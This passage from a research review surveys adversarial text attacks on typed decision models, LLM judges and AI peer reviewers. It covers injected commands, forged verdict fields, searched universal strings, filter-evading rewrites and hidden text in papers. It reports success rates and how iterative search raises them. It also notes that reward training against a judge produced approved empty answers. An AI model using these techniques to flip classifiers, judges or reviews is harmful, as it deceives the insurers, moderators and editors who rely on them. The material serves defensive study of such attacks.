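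The answer key also inflates Jev's 92.9% accuracy before the attacks. If Jev was marked right on all 586 cases where it had supplied the key's answer, it got only about 78% of the other 276 right. Wang et al. and Xu et al. avoid this problem by using public datasets that already had answers.

The reviewers of the edits are also models, and they don't agree very well with each other. Hu and colleagues compared them with another model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, on 52 edits that had flipped a decision and passed the first review. Claude agreed with the first review 75% of the time, but the kappa was only 0.14, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 71% agreement. The stricter review agreed with Claude more, with a kappa of 0.41, partly because Hu and colleagues had used Claude's verdicts to adjust the stricter review's instructions. Neither kappa measures agreement with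 human reviewers.

With reviewers like these, a difference of a few percentage points between two attacks means little. The collapse of the near-miss attack is more credible, because a simple rule removed 135 edits whose new option repeated the correct one, without relying on a model's judgment.

Spotting new facts seems to be easier for a model. Wang and colleagues tested both of their checkers on 30 comments, 20 of which were written to break the rules. Both checkers caught all 20. The one that filters comments during the attack also rejected three of the ten acceptable comments, which makes the attack look weaker than it is.

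### Is a new interpretation a new question?

The invariance argument requires the rule R to stay the same, so comments that reframe the criterion are an awkward case for Wang and colleagues. The attack wasn't allowed to rewrite the question, but it could include arguments for a particular way of applying the criterion. One successful comment, about the search for a phone in a story, used the phone's final location as its argument. Questions of this type are about where a character would look for the phone, which can be somewhere else because the character may not know that somebody has moved it.

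Such a comment arguably swaps one question for another. Wang and colleagues also tried the attack without reframing. On 58 cases, the attack produced 20 margin flips with reframing and 15 without, a difference that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.30). But reframing accounted for 62% of the successes that needed only one comment, so it makes the attack quicker.

Wang and colleagues think these comments work because questions leave their criterion open. If they're right, the theory still has a tension, because R and F don't always determine a single correct answer, and a comment may move the model from one defensible answer to another. For example, if the insurer doesn't define "high risk", both answers are defensible for an honest claim on an expensive laptop. The insurer can fairly object that the claimant shouldn't choose the meaning, but that objection doesn't show that the model's new answer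 is false.

One way round this is to use cases in which a computer program determines the correct answer. Wang and colleagues wrote 18 such records, along with 42 unauthorised additions that asserted facts, reframed the criterion or stated a conclusion. Jev followed five of the 42, or 11.9%. The sample is small and mixes new facts with pure argument, but in those five cases the model's answer was certainly wrong.

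## Why can a small change in the text move the decision?

Researchers have proposed several explanations but have tested only some of them. The arithmetic that turns a model's internal scores into an answer is one part of the explanation that needs no testing.

### The gap between two scores

To answer a yes/no question, a language model computes a score for "yes" and a score for "no". Only the gap between them matters. The standard formula for turning it into a probability of yes is

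p = 1/(1 + e^(−gap))

where the gap is the score for yes minus the score for no, and e is about 2.718. Equal scores give a gap of 0 and a probability of 0.5, so the decision boundary lies at a gap of zero.

Suppose the laptop claim has a gap of 0.4 in favour of "high risk". The probability of "high risk" is 0.60, and the insurer refuses the claim. The claimant then adds a sentence that shifts the gap by −0.8. The new gap is −0.4, the probability falls to 0.40, and the insurer pays. The table applies the same shift to claims with different starting gaps.

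| Gap before | Probability before | Gap after | Probability after | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.60 | −0.4 | 0.40 | yes |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.2 | 0.55 | no |
| 3.0 | 0.95 | 2.2 | 0.90 | no |
| 5.0 | 0.993 | 4.2 | 0.985 | no |

In the table, only the claim nearest the boundary flips. The same shift in score lowers the first claim's probability by 20 percentage points and the last one's by less than 1, because probabilities change little near the top of the scale. An operator who watches only the probabilities of confident cases could therefore miss a large change in the scores.

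Some text moves the gap far enough to flip even confident cases. In the virtual cards example from Hu and colleagues, Jev went from a confidence of 1.00 in the right category to at least 0.96 in the wrong one. That corresponds to a shift in the gap of more than 8, or ten times the shift in the table.

A high probability may also make a decision look harder to flip than it is. Some typed decision models divide their scores by a fixed number, the *temperature*, which developers choose so that the probabilities match how often the model is right. In an invented example, a temperature of 0.1 turns a gap of 0.4 into 4, and the probability becomes 0.98. The claimant's sentence still shifts the original gap by −0.8, to −0.4, and the probability drops to 0.02. Developers fit the temperature to ordinary cases, so it is a poor guide to how the model reacts to text that someone wrote to move it.

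Some experimental evidence suggests that margins matter. In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) gave Jev 510 cases in which it had to choose a software agent's next action after the agent had read planted instructions. Even when a program could revise the planted text using Jev's probabilities, it obtained the attacker's action in only 3.5% of cases, or about 18. Only one of these successes was among the 468 cases where the margin was wide and the planted text was a small part of what the agent had read. The other 17 or so were among the remaining 42 cases, where the margin was small or the attacker had written most of the text. Wu and Lim noticed this pattern after the fact and don't claim that it is causal.

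Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried a more direct test in *Same Attack, Different Judge*. They added harmless text to harmful requests, some meant to be near the decision boundary and others far from it. The added text had almost no effect on either group. But they later found that the "near" requests were further from the boundary than the "far" ones, so the result doesn't show whether distance from the boundary matters.

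### Inside an LLM judge

The scores come from the model's *hidden state*, a long list of numbers that represents the text it has read so far. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, examined this step in LLM judges that check answers to maths and other reasoning problems and reply "yes" or "no". The model has a list of weights for each word it could write next, and it multiplies these by the last hidden state to get the word's score. The gap is therefore

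gap = (w_yes − w_no) · h + b

where h is the hidden state, w_yes and w_no are the two lists of weights, and b is a constant. This *linear readout* is a weighted sum, like the one in the spam filters of 2004, except that the judge weighs numbers that come out of a very complicated computation instead of the words themselves.

Li, Wu and Liu collected short strings that made judges approve wrong answers. In their harshest test, a string replaced the whole answer. For 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, at least one string worked on more than 90% of the wrong answers that the judge had rejected. The strings were less effective when added to the end of a wrong solution, which is closer to what an attacker would do. At least one string then worked 58.1% of the time on the most vulnerable judge and 27.5% on another, but no more than 23% on the Qwen and Gemma judges.

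In three of the models, Li, Wu and Liu compared the hidden state with and without each successful string. The state has between 2,560 and 3,584 numbers, so it could move in thousands of independent directions. But 40% to 60% of the variation in the shifts lay along a single direction. The average shift also pointed slightly more towards "yes" than expected by chance. Most of the movement had no effect on the gap.

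They call this finding descriptive rather than causal, which is an important caveat. They looked only at strings that had worked. A string that flips "no" to "yes" must have moved the hidden state towards "yes", so they were almost certain to find movement in that direction. The similarity between the shifts is more surprising, but it could be a side effect of the strings resembling each other. To establish a cause, someone would have to block movement in the shared direction and see whether the strings stopped working.

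Geometry also doesn't explain why a particular text moves the hidden state. Sometimes the text contains no argument at all. When Li, Wu and Liu trained a small model using one judge's approval as the reward, 88% of the wrong answers that the judge approved were empty.

### Questions that leave room for interpretation

Wang and colleagues think their comments work by supplying an interpretation when the question leaves a criterion open. If so, the comments should work best on *holistic* questions, which require weighing a whole case, and worst where there is a clear rule to check.

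Their results are consistent with this. Counting only flips that passed the independent check for new facts, their attack on Jev succeeded on 59.7% of questions about long narratives, compared with 17.6% of yes/no questions about a passage and 15.5% of ratings of short film reviews.

But the narrative questions were also harder. Jev got 71 of 100 right, compared with 91 of the yes/no questions, and 4.4% of its narrative decisions flipped when Wang and colleagues sent the same question again. None of its other decisions did. An opinion that named a wrong answer without interpreting the criterion flipped 50.0% of the narrative decisions and none of the yes/no ones. So perhaps many of the narrative cases were close to the decision boundary. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation either, because Jev was least accurate on the film reviews, with 58 right, and the attack succeeded least often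 there. A better test would be to attack the same cases twice, once with a vague criterion and once with an explicit one. Wang and colleagues recommend explicit criteria but didn't make this comparison.

Li, Huang and colleagues found a similar difference between tasks. They compared the moderation of harmful requests, where the model checks for listed hazards, with phishing detection, where it weighs an email's sender, links, urgency and tone together. They added forged fields to the input, such as a result from an earlier safety check. On moderation, none of the eight forgeries got any of Jev's 79 flagged requests through. On phishing, the most effective forgeries got 19% to 29% of the 62 flagged emails through. With GPT-6 Astra, an ordinary language model, the forgeries got at most 9% of flagged requests and up to 33% of flagged emails through.

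The forged fields worked on phishing when they stated a verdict on the email. Fields that only claimed authority, such as an administrator's approval, got 3% to 5% of phishing emails past the model. A holistic question may make the model more likely to rely on a stated verdict, but the experiment didn't test this.

Other differences between the two tasks could also have produced the result. A harmful request passed only if Jev's probability for every listed hazard fell below 0.35, whereas an email passed once the probability of phishing fell below 0.5, so the moderation attacks often had to lower Jev's probabilities by more. One of the listed hazards was an attempt to manipulate the model, and two of the forgeries raised Jev's probability for that hazard. A forged field is evidence of manipulation, which the phishing question doesn't cover.

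Even a question with a fixed list of hazards can be read in two ways. One moderation question asked how much harm would follow if a chat assistant complied with the message. Li, Huang and colleagues added a sentence that narrowed each harmful request to a general explanation of people's motives. This got 56% of the flagged requests past GPT-6 Astra but only 9% past Jev. The researchers think Jev was scoring the harmful request inside the message, while the language models were scoring the mild answer to the narrowed request. Both readings are defensible, so some of these passes may not have been mistakes.

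The developer's wording can also move the decision, even without an attacker. In *TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark for typed decision models, rewording the same rule changed the strongest model's accuracy by 24 percentage points.

### Framing effects

Wang and colleagues compare the influence of such comments to the *framing effect*, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1981. People tend to prefer a guaranteed outcome when the wording presents the outcomes as gains, and they take more risks when it presents the same outcomes as losses.

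Language models show a similar effect. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) found that all six models chose a safe option less often when the wording was about losses rather than gains, by 27 to 79 percentage points. More information about the case usually reduced this difference. GPT-4.1's fell from 62 points to 4 when it had four extra pieces of information. This supports the idea that wording matters more when less is known about the case, although GPT-4o-mini's difference rose from 60 points to 66.

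When reframing changes a model's high-stakes advice, it usually moves the advice to or from "uncertain" rather than between yes and no. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, gave seven models 240 scenarios about medical treatment, investments and other serious decisions. Each scenario stated either the chance of success or the matching chance of failure, and the models could recommend yes, no or uncertain. The recommendation changed in 32.4% of comparisons. Of those changes, 98.1% were to or from "uncertain", and only 0.63% of all comparisons switched directly between yes and no. This is roughly what we would expect, since a modest shift should move a case into the neighbouring category. Whether such a change matters depends on how the software handles "uncertain".

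In a smaller experiment with three models, Zhang and colleagues also converted the probabilities into a standard form before the model answered. This cut the changes from 34.2% to 6.7%, so most of the effect came from how the text expressed the probability. The experiment doesn't explain why models are sensitive to this. One guess is that they learn it from human writing.

Jev doesn't fit that guess very well. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), Jev chose the certain option in almost every run of a classic framing problem, whatever the wording. In an edited version of the problem, it did so in all 1,000 runs, even though the loss wording lowered its probability for the risky option by an average of 10.7 percentage points. Loss wording tends to have the opposite effect on people, making them more likely to choose the risky option.

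### Instructions and data in the same text

Ordinary language models receive instructions and data in the same prompt, so they have to rely on training to separate the instructions they should follow from the text they should judge. Many people therefore explain a successful prompt injection by saying that the model followed a command in the text it was supposed to judge. This is plausible when the model gives exactly the answer the command names, as usually happened when Hu and colleagues tested injected commands on Jev.

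Obedience doesn't explain everything. In Wu and Lim's experiments, the model took the attacker's action in 2.0% of calls when the planted text simply requested it, and in none when the text also told the model to ignore its previous instructions. A model that obeyed whatever it read should have complied more often with the added phrase. Hu and colleagues had a very different success rate. A difference in the planted text may partly explain this, since their commands named an answer to the question Jev was considering, while Wu and Lim's text asked an assistant to do something. Hu and colleagues also searched much harder for wording that worked.

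Hu and colleagues also tested their attacks on two open models that choose the option whose meaning is most similar to the input and don't follow instructions. Injected commands still flipped 44.0% and 48.9% of these models' correct decisions, although the models rarely chose the option the attacker wanted. Some injected commands must therefore work just by changing what the text is about.

The format of a conversation can also matter. Chat models use special markers to show where each speaker's turn begins, and some of the strings that Li, Wu and Liu collected imitate these markers. When they removed every string that contained such a marker, an unusual symbol, a verdict word or a phrase announcing the answer, the success rate fell from 30.4% to 1.4% on a judge called Omni-Judge, but only from 98.3% to 94.5% on Qwen3-30B. Ordinary text also fooled Qwen3-30B, so the cause can evidently differ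 between models.

### Option names and their order

The best-tested explanation concerns the names of the options. In a typed decision model, each option has a short name, such as "yes", and a task-specific definition that is supposed to determine the answer. In *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) swapped the definitions so that "yes" meant, for example, that a computer log needed no human attention. The input included the swapped definitions, so a model that followed them would have returned the other name.

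Jev often kept the same name, which changed its decision. This happened on 32.5% of 1,200 questions with the names "yes" and "no", but on only 2.1% with "0" and "1". Laya, an open model, flipped on 76.9% with "yes" and "no" and 6.5% with "0" and "1". Laya's ranking of the cases was also reversed. Cases that deserved a yes now tended to score lower than the others, so moving the threshold wouldn't have helped. Random strings of letters and digits worked about as well as "0" and "1", which suggests that the names' meaning causes the problem.

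In *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026) looked for the cause. An ordinary language model had the same problem even though it lacked the component Sun and colleagues had blamed, which restricts the model to the permitted answers. Azizi and colleagues noticed that Laya's software writes each option's name in front of its definition, while a similar model called Von receives only the definition. So they changed that one line of code in both systems without changing the models.

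When Azizi and colleagues removed the names, Laya's decisions no longer depended on them at all. Von developed the same problem after they added names, and its accuracy fell from 85.1% to 22.8% when names and definitions conflicted. This is much stronger evidence than the other explanations have, because the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the suspected cause and appeared when they introduced it. They couldn't repeat the experiment on Jev because its code is closed. On ordinary classification tasks, where the names are informative, removing them lowered the accuracy of one version of Laya from 84.9% to 80.7%.

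The laptop claimant normally can't rename the insurer's options, so this weakness is mostly the developer's problem. It shows that a model may respond to a familiar word more than to the rule it was given. Azizi and colleagues found a related failure with negated yes/no questions. Negating the questions reversed the correct answers, but the typed decision models' probabilities barely changed.

The order of the options may also affect the decision, and it matters too when a model compares several résumés. Azizi and colleagues' models at first appeared to prefer one position. In two of the three versions of Laya, this preference disappeared once both options had equally detailed definitions, so those versions had been favouring the more specific text.

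Reordering the options flipped only 2.4% of Jev's correct decisions in Hu and colleagues' tests. Reordering the evidence in questions that required several steps of reasoning flipped 72.0%, but only 25 questions were eligible. The size of the effect also depends on the rest of the input. *When Do Typed Decision Models Work in Transportation?* (2026) tested Jev on predicting which form of transport travellers would choose. Changing the order of the options moved its accuracy by 2.2 percentage points with one wording of the question and by 17.5 with another.

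## Which kinds of text change decisions, and how often?

Hu and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing twelve kinds of edit on Jev with 862 questions from 71 scenarios, such as routing support tickets and moderating content. Overall, the edits flipped 46.3% of the decisions that Jev had got right. This average isn't very informative because the edits ranged from almost never working to almost always working, depending on the kind.

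### Rewording and arguing

The twelve methods belong to four families. Linguistic edits change letters, words or sentences but keep the meaning. Contextual edits add an irrelevant anecdote, an outsider's opinion or a flawed argument. Hijacking edits are meant to take over the task, for example with a command or a false claim of authority. Structural edits reorder the evidence or options, or add options. For most methods, a language model wrote edits for each question and revised them based on Jev's answers until one worked or the budget ran out.

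| Change | Correct decisions flipped | 95% confidence interval | Median queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the options | 2.4% | 1.0–3.8% | 24 |
| Paraphrasing a sentence | 8.0% | 5.6–10.6% | 18 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 9.1% | 6.3–12.1% | 109 |
| Adding a third party's opinion | 57.5% | 50.4–63.8% | 24 |
| Adding a flawed argument | 77.2% | 71.0–82.8% | 24 |
| Adding a direct command | 92.0% | 88.3–95.0% | 24 |

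Jev was fairly robust to rewording that kept the same content, but vulnerable to added text that favoured a wrong answer. Misspellings flipped 24.1% of decisions, more than the other linguistic edits did, but finding one that worked took a median of 578 queries. False claims of authority flipped 86.1% of decisions, compared with only 21.1% when a wrong option's own description recommended choosing it.

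Irrelevant anecdotes flipped 67.4% of decisions. This figure is less reliable than the others because the reviewing models rejected more than half of the anecdotes for possibly changing the correct answer. The results for reordered evidence (72.0%) and near-miss options (8.3%) also rest on few valid cases.

The labels in the table can overlap. The added opinions, arguments and commands were 30 to 180 words long, and the model that wrote them could include misleading claims or invented changes to the scoring rules, so a "command" could also contain an argument.

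Attackers usually got the particular wrong answer they wanted. On choice questions, commands produced that answer 92.2% of the time and flawed arguments 71.0%. The overall success rate was lower for choice questions (40.0%) than for yes/no questions (52.3%) or scores (52.8%). This is mainly because two of the weaker methods, reordering the options and promoting one of them, apply only to choice questions.

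### What more attempts are worth

Much of this success depends on the attacker being able to try again. In a separate comparison, Hu and colleagues found that a single proposed edit succeeded 13.1% of the time, compared with 43.2% for the full search.

The first version of their benchmark, from September 2026, allowed only one attempt with a fixed text and counted any change from Jev's earlier answer as a flip. Sending the identical question again changed 1.0% of the answers, and paraphrasing it changed 1.5%. An outsider's opinion changed 12.1%, and the best of three commands changed 10.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. Commands were far more effective than the opinion only in the later version, which allowed a search.

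Other studies of Jev 1.13 also report much higher success after a search, with one exception.

| Added text | Study | First attempt | After a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a different action | Wu and Lim | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Claimed verdict, usually with a command | Birur and colleagues | 7.5% | 36.6% |
| Direct command | Hu and colleagues | 8.9% | 92.0% |
| Third party's opinion | Hu and colleagues | 12.1% | 57.5% |
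| Background information | Xu and colleagues | 16.9% | 61.4% |

The two columns aren't fully comparable. The figures from Hu and colleagues come from two versions of the benchmark with different questions, and in the first version the commands were in the developer's question rather than in the case file. The 7.5% from Birur and colleagues is an average over nine fixed texts, six of them in a disguised encoding. Still, these differences seem too small to explain gaps this large.

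Xu and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison because they used the same questions and writing model throughout. A background sentence written without any target in mind produced the chosen wrong answer in 2.2% of cases. When the writing model knew which wrong answer to aim for, one sentence produced it in 16.9% of cases, and up to 64 attempts raised this to 61.4%. The final text could be short, since a single added sentence was enough to change 41.5% of Jev's correct decisions.

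High confidence gave Jev limited protection. The search flipped 45.5% of decisions where Jev had given the correct answer a probability of at least 0.9. The task mattered more than confidence, and the search flipped Jev's decisions on 40.0% of legal questions and 85.7% of questions about which software tool to use next. Many of the additions counted in these rates introduced new facts, so the rates aren't directly comparable with those for pure arguments.

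### Why do commands fail in some experiments?

Wu and Lim got the attacker's action in only 9 of 510 cases at the first attempt. In *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026), well-known commands from earlier research didn't change any correct answers in 10,240 paired tests, even when the added text included a forged copy of Jev's output. These results seem hard to reconcile with a success rate of 92.0%.

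The number of attempts explains part of the difference. Liu and colleagues used fixed commands, and so did Wu and Lim when they measured 1.8%. When Wu and Lim allowed 24 more attempts per case, their figure rose only to 3.5%, whereas a successful search by Hu and colleagues typically took 24 queries in total.

How the text varied between attempts was probably more important. Wu and Lim's program put different stock phrases around the same request. Hu and colleagues had a language model write new text for each question, so it could give reasons that fitted the case.

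The studies also differed in the decisions Jev had to make. In Wu and Lim's cases, a software agent had looked something up for a user, and the result contained a planted request. Jev could finish the user's task, use the same tool again or carry out the planted request. An unrelated request is a poor reason to think the user's task requires the requested action, and Jev mostly ignored such requests.

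A request to send emergency services accounted for 14 of the 18 successes after the search. It worked in 14 of its 17 settings, while the other 29 requests together worked in 4 of 493. Perhaps Jev treated an apparent emergency as a good reason to interrupt the task. If so, some of the successes depended on what the attacker asked for rather than on a general tendency to follow commands.

Liu and colleagues tested commands that were closer to those of Hu and colleagues, because they named a wrong answer to the question Jev was considering. But the commands were generic and the questions simple, such as whether an email mentioned a course. Naming the wrong answer is evidently not enough to make a command work.

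Scoring makes a smaller difference. Hu and colleagues exclude edits that their reviewers rejected. If they had counted those as failed attacks, the success rate for commands would fall from 92.0% to roughly 64%, still far above the other two results. Wu and Lim count an attack as a success only if it produces the attacker's chosen action. Hu and colleagues count any wrong answer, but their commands nearly always produced the one the attacker chose.

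The best explanation is that stock commands rarely work on Jev, while text tailored to the question and revised after each failure often does. It's less clear how much the type of decision contributes. Finding out would require running Hu and colleagues' search on Wu and Lim's cases.

### Arguments that add no facts

Wang and colleagues set the attacker a harder task. The attacker could add up to ten comments of at most 400 characters, each labelled as external, and the comments could argue for an answer but not state any new fact about the case. These *fact-invariant comments* flipped 75 of Jev's 216 correct decisions (34.7%). Successful attacks took 14.3 queries on average.

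The comments reinterpreted a fact, added a step of reasoning, reframed the criterion or argued for a wrong answer. On a subset of 59 cases, the full attack, which gave the writing model these four options, flipped 21 decisions. With a general instruction to write persuasive comments instead, it flipped only 5, partly because the writing model kept inventing facts and the checker kept rejecting them. A more elaborate search strategy barely helped.

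Tailored comments also flipped more decisions than a fixed opinion when the question was fairly clear. They flipped 22.0% of Jev's yes/no decisions about a passage of text, while the fixed opinion from the first benchmark by Hu and colleagues flipped none.

A model that writes better would probably flip more decisions. Most of the experiments used Gemma 4, a small open model with 12 billion parameters, to write the comments. When Wang and colleagues used GPT-6 Luna instead, the share of decisions flipped without new facts rose from 34% to 58% on the subset. The main figure of 34.7% is therefore best read as what an attacker can achieve with a small model, and models that write better than Luna already exist.

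### One text for many documents

In the attacks described so far, the attacker had to find new text for every case. Liu and colleagues asked whether one short text could work on many documents. To write it, they used a program instead of a language model. The program made simple changes to a few words and kept the versions that moved Jev's probabilities in the direction they wanted. The text could never mention the subject of the question, so adding it couldn't change the correct answer from "yes" to "no".

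In the first experiment, a separate search for each document flipped 58 of 180 confident, correct answers (32%) across nine datasets. Most successful searches needed more than 1,000 queries, but querying Jev 2,000 times for one email took only about two minutes and cost about ten cents.

They then used ten documents to search for one text per dataset. These texts flipped the decisions on 114 of 264 documents not used in the search (43%), while a neutral note of similar purpose flipped none. The success rate ranged from 10% for news articles to 67% for patents.

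On encyclopedia entries, the shared text flipped the decision on 63% of the documents, even though searching document by document had succeeded on only 5% of its targets. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a decision is safe.

Some of the texts also worked on different questions. On average, a text found on one dataset flipped the decision on 18% of the documents in another. The most effective text, found on full scientific papers with a question about computer science, flipped the decision on 90% to 100% of the documents in five other datasets, including one where the question was whether a news item was about sport.

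The laptop claimant gets only one decision per claim and can't see the insurer's probabilities. But if one text works on many questions, the claimant could find it elsewhere and use it without testing the insurer's system.

On the nine datasets, Liu and colleagues tested only changes from "yes" to "no", so their results don't show that an attacker could do the reverse. The texts were short and contained no commands, but a careful human reader would probably find many of them odd. Removing or rearranging parts of the texts cut the success rate to 4% or less.

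Liu and colleagues tried the same approach on records of software agents' actions, which Jev had to judge as safe or unsafe. A single added note, claiming that a reviewer had found the record safe, changed the verdict on 9 of 30 unsafe records in one benchmark. In another benchmark, a text found in the same way changed the verdict on only 1 of 30.

### Are other decision models safer?

Jev is the most heavily tested typed decision model, but it doesn't seem to be the most vulnerable. Wang and colleagues ran their attack on five other models and flipped 47% to 67% of the decisions that both the model and Jev had originally got right. On the same cases, the attack flipped 15% to 31% of Jev's decisions. Larger models weren't consistently safer. Among the three versions of Kev, the attack's success rate fell from 62% on the smallest to 48% on the middle one, but was almost the same on the largest,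 at 47%.

Birur and colleagues compared seven models on 240 real texts from 16 tasks, including legal clauses, customer complaints and computer code. They tried to make each model give every wrong answer to every question, which gave them 990 targets per model. The attack percentages in the table count only cases the model had answered correctly.

| Model | Correct before the attack | Chosen wrong answer, fixed texts | Chosen wrong answer, after a search | Cases where every wrong answer was obtainable |
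|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 99.2% | 6.3% | 31.6% | 20.2% |
| Jev 1.13 | 98.3% | 7.5% | 36.6% | 21.9% |
| Strands 2B | 90.4% | 8.8% | 57.3% | 39.6% |
| Clef | 95.4% | 16.1% | 69.1% | 37.6% |
| Decider 4B | 90.8% | 9.9% | 78.9% | 58.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.0% | 20.9% | 88.2% | 77.2% |
| GLiNER2.5 | 65.0% | 33.1% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

Clef and GPT-6 Luna have similar accuracy, but their attack success rates differ by 19 percentage points. The searches on all seven models cost $32.27 in total.

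Birur and colleagues report lower rates for Jev than Xu and colleagues do, but much of the difference comes from the choice of target. Xu and colleagues targeted the wrong answer that Jev was already most likely to give, while Birur and colleagues averaged over all the wrong answers, including implausible ones. Birur and colleagues could obtain at least one wrong answer on about 64% of the cases that Jev 1.13 had answered correctly, close to the 61.4% that Xu and colleagues found.

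The last column depends partly on how many wrong answers a question has. A yes/no question has only one, so a single success gives the attacker full control. On questions with at least five, the attack could obtain all the wrong answers in only one or two of 105 cases for the two versions of Jev, compared with 66 of 103 for GPT-6 Luna, though a dishonest claimant would usually need just one wrong answer.

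Attacks can also carry over from one model to another. Hu and colleagues applied the edits they had found on Jev, unchanged, to eight open models. The edits flipped between 34.0% and 51.7% of those models' correct decisions, which is similar to the rate on Jev.

A text that changes a decision through one interface may not work through another, even with the same model. Birur and colleagues found texts that made GPT-6 Luna give a chosen answer through OpenAI's Decisions API, but only 28.0% of them still worked on its ordinary chat interface. When they searched for texts directly on the chat interface, they succeeded in 76.5% of cases. Each text was specific to one case and one answer, which may have made it less likely to transfer.

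The evidence on whether extra training or reasoning helps models resist these attacks is mixed. Hu and colleagues compared an open model before and after additional reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, and the attacks' success rate didn't change. In another pair of models, attacks succeeded 2.6 percentage points more often against the version that could reason before answering. But reasoning made attacks on GPT-6 Luna's chat interface less successful.

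### Rewriting the text for a general-purpose model

Rewording looked fairly harmless in the tests on Jev, but Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) got much higher success rates with rewrites in *From Insight to Exploit*. They tested two older general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. The models had to recognise spam, hate speech, toxic comments or fake news, and the attacker wanted them to let such material through.

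Two methods, StaDec and DyDec, have language models rewrite the text for up to eight rounds while trying to keep it similar to the original. DyDec also uses an analysis of why the classifier gave its answer. Unlike most of the attackers in the tests on Jev, the attacker here had access only to the model's answer, not its probabilities. The table gives the range of success rates across five datasets.

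| Change | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, synonyms and unguided paraphrases | 0–1% | 0–1% |
| Injected commands | 38–100% | 0–6% |
| StaDec rewrites | 60–100% | 25–92% |
| DyDec rewrites | 61–100% | 47–97% |

Commands often worked on Llama but hardly ever on GPT-4o. Sultana and colleagues say this is because GPT-4o was trained to prioritize the developer's instructions. The rewrites contained no instructions, so that training didn't stop them.

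However, some of the rewrites probably changed the correct answer. Sultana and colleagues found that rewritten hate speech and toxic comments were often less aggressive than the originals, and a filter is right to allow a message that is no longer hateful. Rewritten spam sometimes lost its suspicious links and phone numbers, and rewritten fake news sometimes gained fictional scenarios. A language model checked whether the meaning had stayed the same, but it missed some of these changes.

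The same problem affects the results on transfer. Rewrites that had fooled GPT-4o also worked 68% to 100% of the time when Sultana and colleagues tried them on other classifiers. This could mean that the models share a weakness, but we would also expect it if the rewriting had made the text harmless.

These results don't contradict the low rates for paraphrasing on Jev, because the unguided paraphrases, which stayed closer to the original, also failed here. The high rates apply to looser rewrites, and it isn't clear how many of those a human reader would still call spam or hate speech.

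### How far do the rates generalise?

Most of these percentages describe Jev 1.13 on benchmark questions, and an insurer shouldn't expect to see the same numbers in its own system. Even between Jev 1.13 and the next version, the attack success rate fell from 36.6% to 31.6% in tests by Birur and colleagues. An operator who measures the risk once may have an outdated figure after the next update.

The general pattern is more likely to hold, because several teams using different questions and methods found that searching for an attack text works better than using a fixed one, often by a lot. They also found successful attacks on every typed decision model they tested, although success rates varied widely.

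The ranking of different kinds of text is less reliable. In the first version of the benchmark by Hu and colleagues, the most effective command flipped 13.1% of yes/no decisions and an opinion flipped 6.1%. On questions that asked for a score, the opinion flipped 10.6% and no command flipped more than 4.3%. An insurer could therefore change which attack works best by asking for a risk score instead of a yes or no.

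Benchmarks may also contain too many easy cases. In the first version of Hu and colleagues' benchmark, single attempts flipped 4.0% of decisions on questions that Jev had answered consistently and 16.4% on the remaining questions, which people had reviewed. An organisation that uses a model mainly for difficult cases might therefore see a higher flip rate than the benchmark averages.

Most of the attackers in these studies could query the model many times and see its exact probabilities, which an ordinary claimant can't do. Sultana and colleagues' results suggest that the probabilities aren't essential, but their attackers still got several attempts.

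The share of the file that the attacker writes may also matter. Wu and Lim's attack almost never overcame a wide margin when the planted text was a small part of the material, but it succeeded in 4 of 29 cases where the attacker had written most of the material. These are small numbers from one experiment, and the successes came from only a few kinds of request. If the pattern is real, short insurance claims are hard to defend, because the claimant's own statement may be most of what the model has to go on.

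## Can authors sway an AI reviewer?

An AI reviewer relies almost entirely on text written by authors who want their paper accepted. In ordinary peer review, a journal or conference sends each paper to a few other researchers, who describe its strengths and weaknesses and often score it. An editor (at a conference, an *area chair*) then uses their reviews to recommend acceptance or rejection. Most of the evidence on AI reviewers comes from machine-learning conferences such as ICLR, which is convenient to study because it also publishes the papers it rejects.

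### Where models enter peer review

Some conferences use models officially. King and Worthington (2026) report in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that the largest trial so far was at the AAAI-26 conference, which added a labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. Lin (2026) explains in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* that these AI reviews gave no scores and that senior committee members saw them first. ICLR 2025 instead used a model to check human reviews. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) describes a trial with more than 20,000 reviews, in which the model flagged vague or unprofessional comments and suggested improvements to 43% of the reviews.

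A model's scores can also determine which papers people review. At Agents4Science, a 2025 conference that allowed AI-generated papers, three models reviewed each submission, and human experts then reviewed only those that scored above 4.0. A flipped decision matters most in this arrangement because no person reviews the papers that fall below the threshold.

Some reviewers use a model without being asked. Pangram, the detection company behind Sahoo and colleagues' estimate of AI-generated reviews at ICLR, classed only 43% of the reviews there as entirely human-written. Such detectors make mistakes, but reviewers also admit to using models. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an experiment at ICML 2026 that randomly assigned some reviewers to a ban on language models or to a limited-use policy. In an anonymous survey with 1,486 responses, 22.5% of the reviewers under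 the ban said they had used a model anyway. Under the limited-use policy, 36.5% admitted at least one forbidden use.

The use of AI reviewers will probably grow, because their reviews are getting good. King and Worthington found AI reviews better than carefully selected human ones on every measure they could construct. That is a strong claim, and it isn't evidence of how well the models handle papers written to fool them.

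### Hidden text

Sahoo and colleagues simulated a reviewer who gives a paper to a model and trusts the result. They added text that a human reader wouldn't see but software would extract from the file and pass to the model. They tried 15 kinds of hidden text on 13 models. The 200 documents were 125 papers that ICLR had rejected, 45 that it had accepted, and 30 blank templates. They tested five commercial models on only 50 of these to save money.

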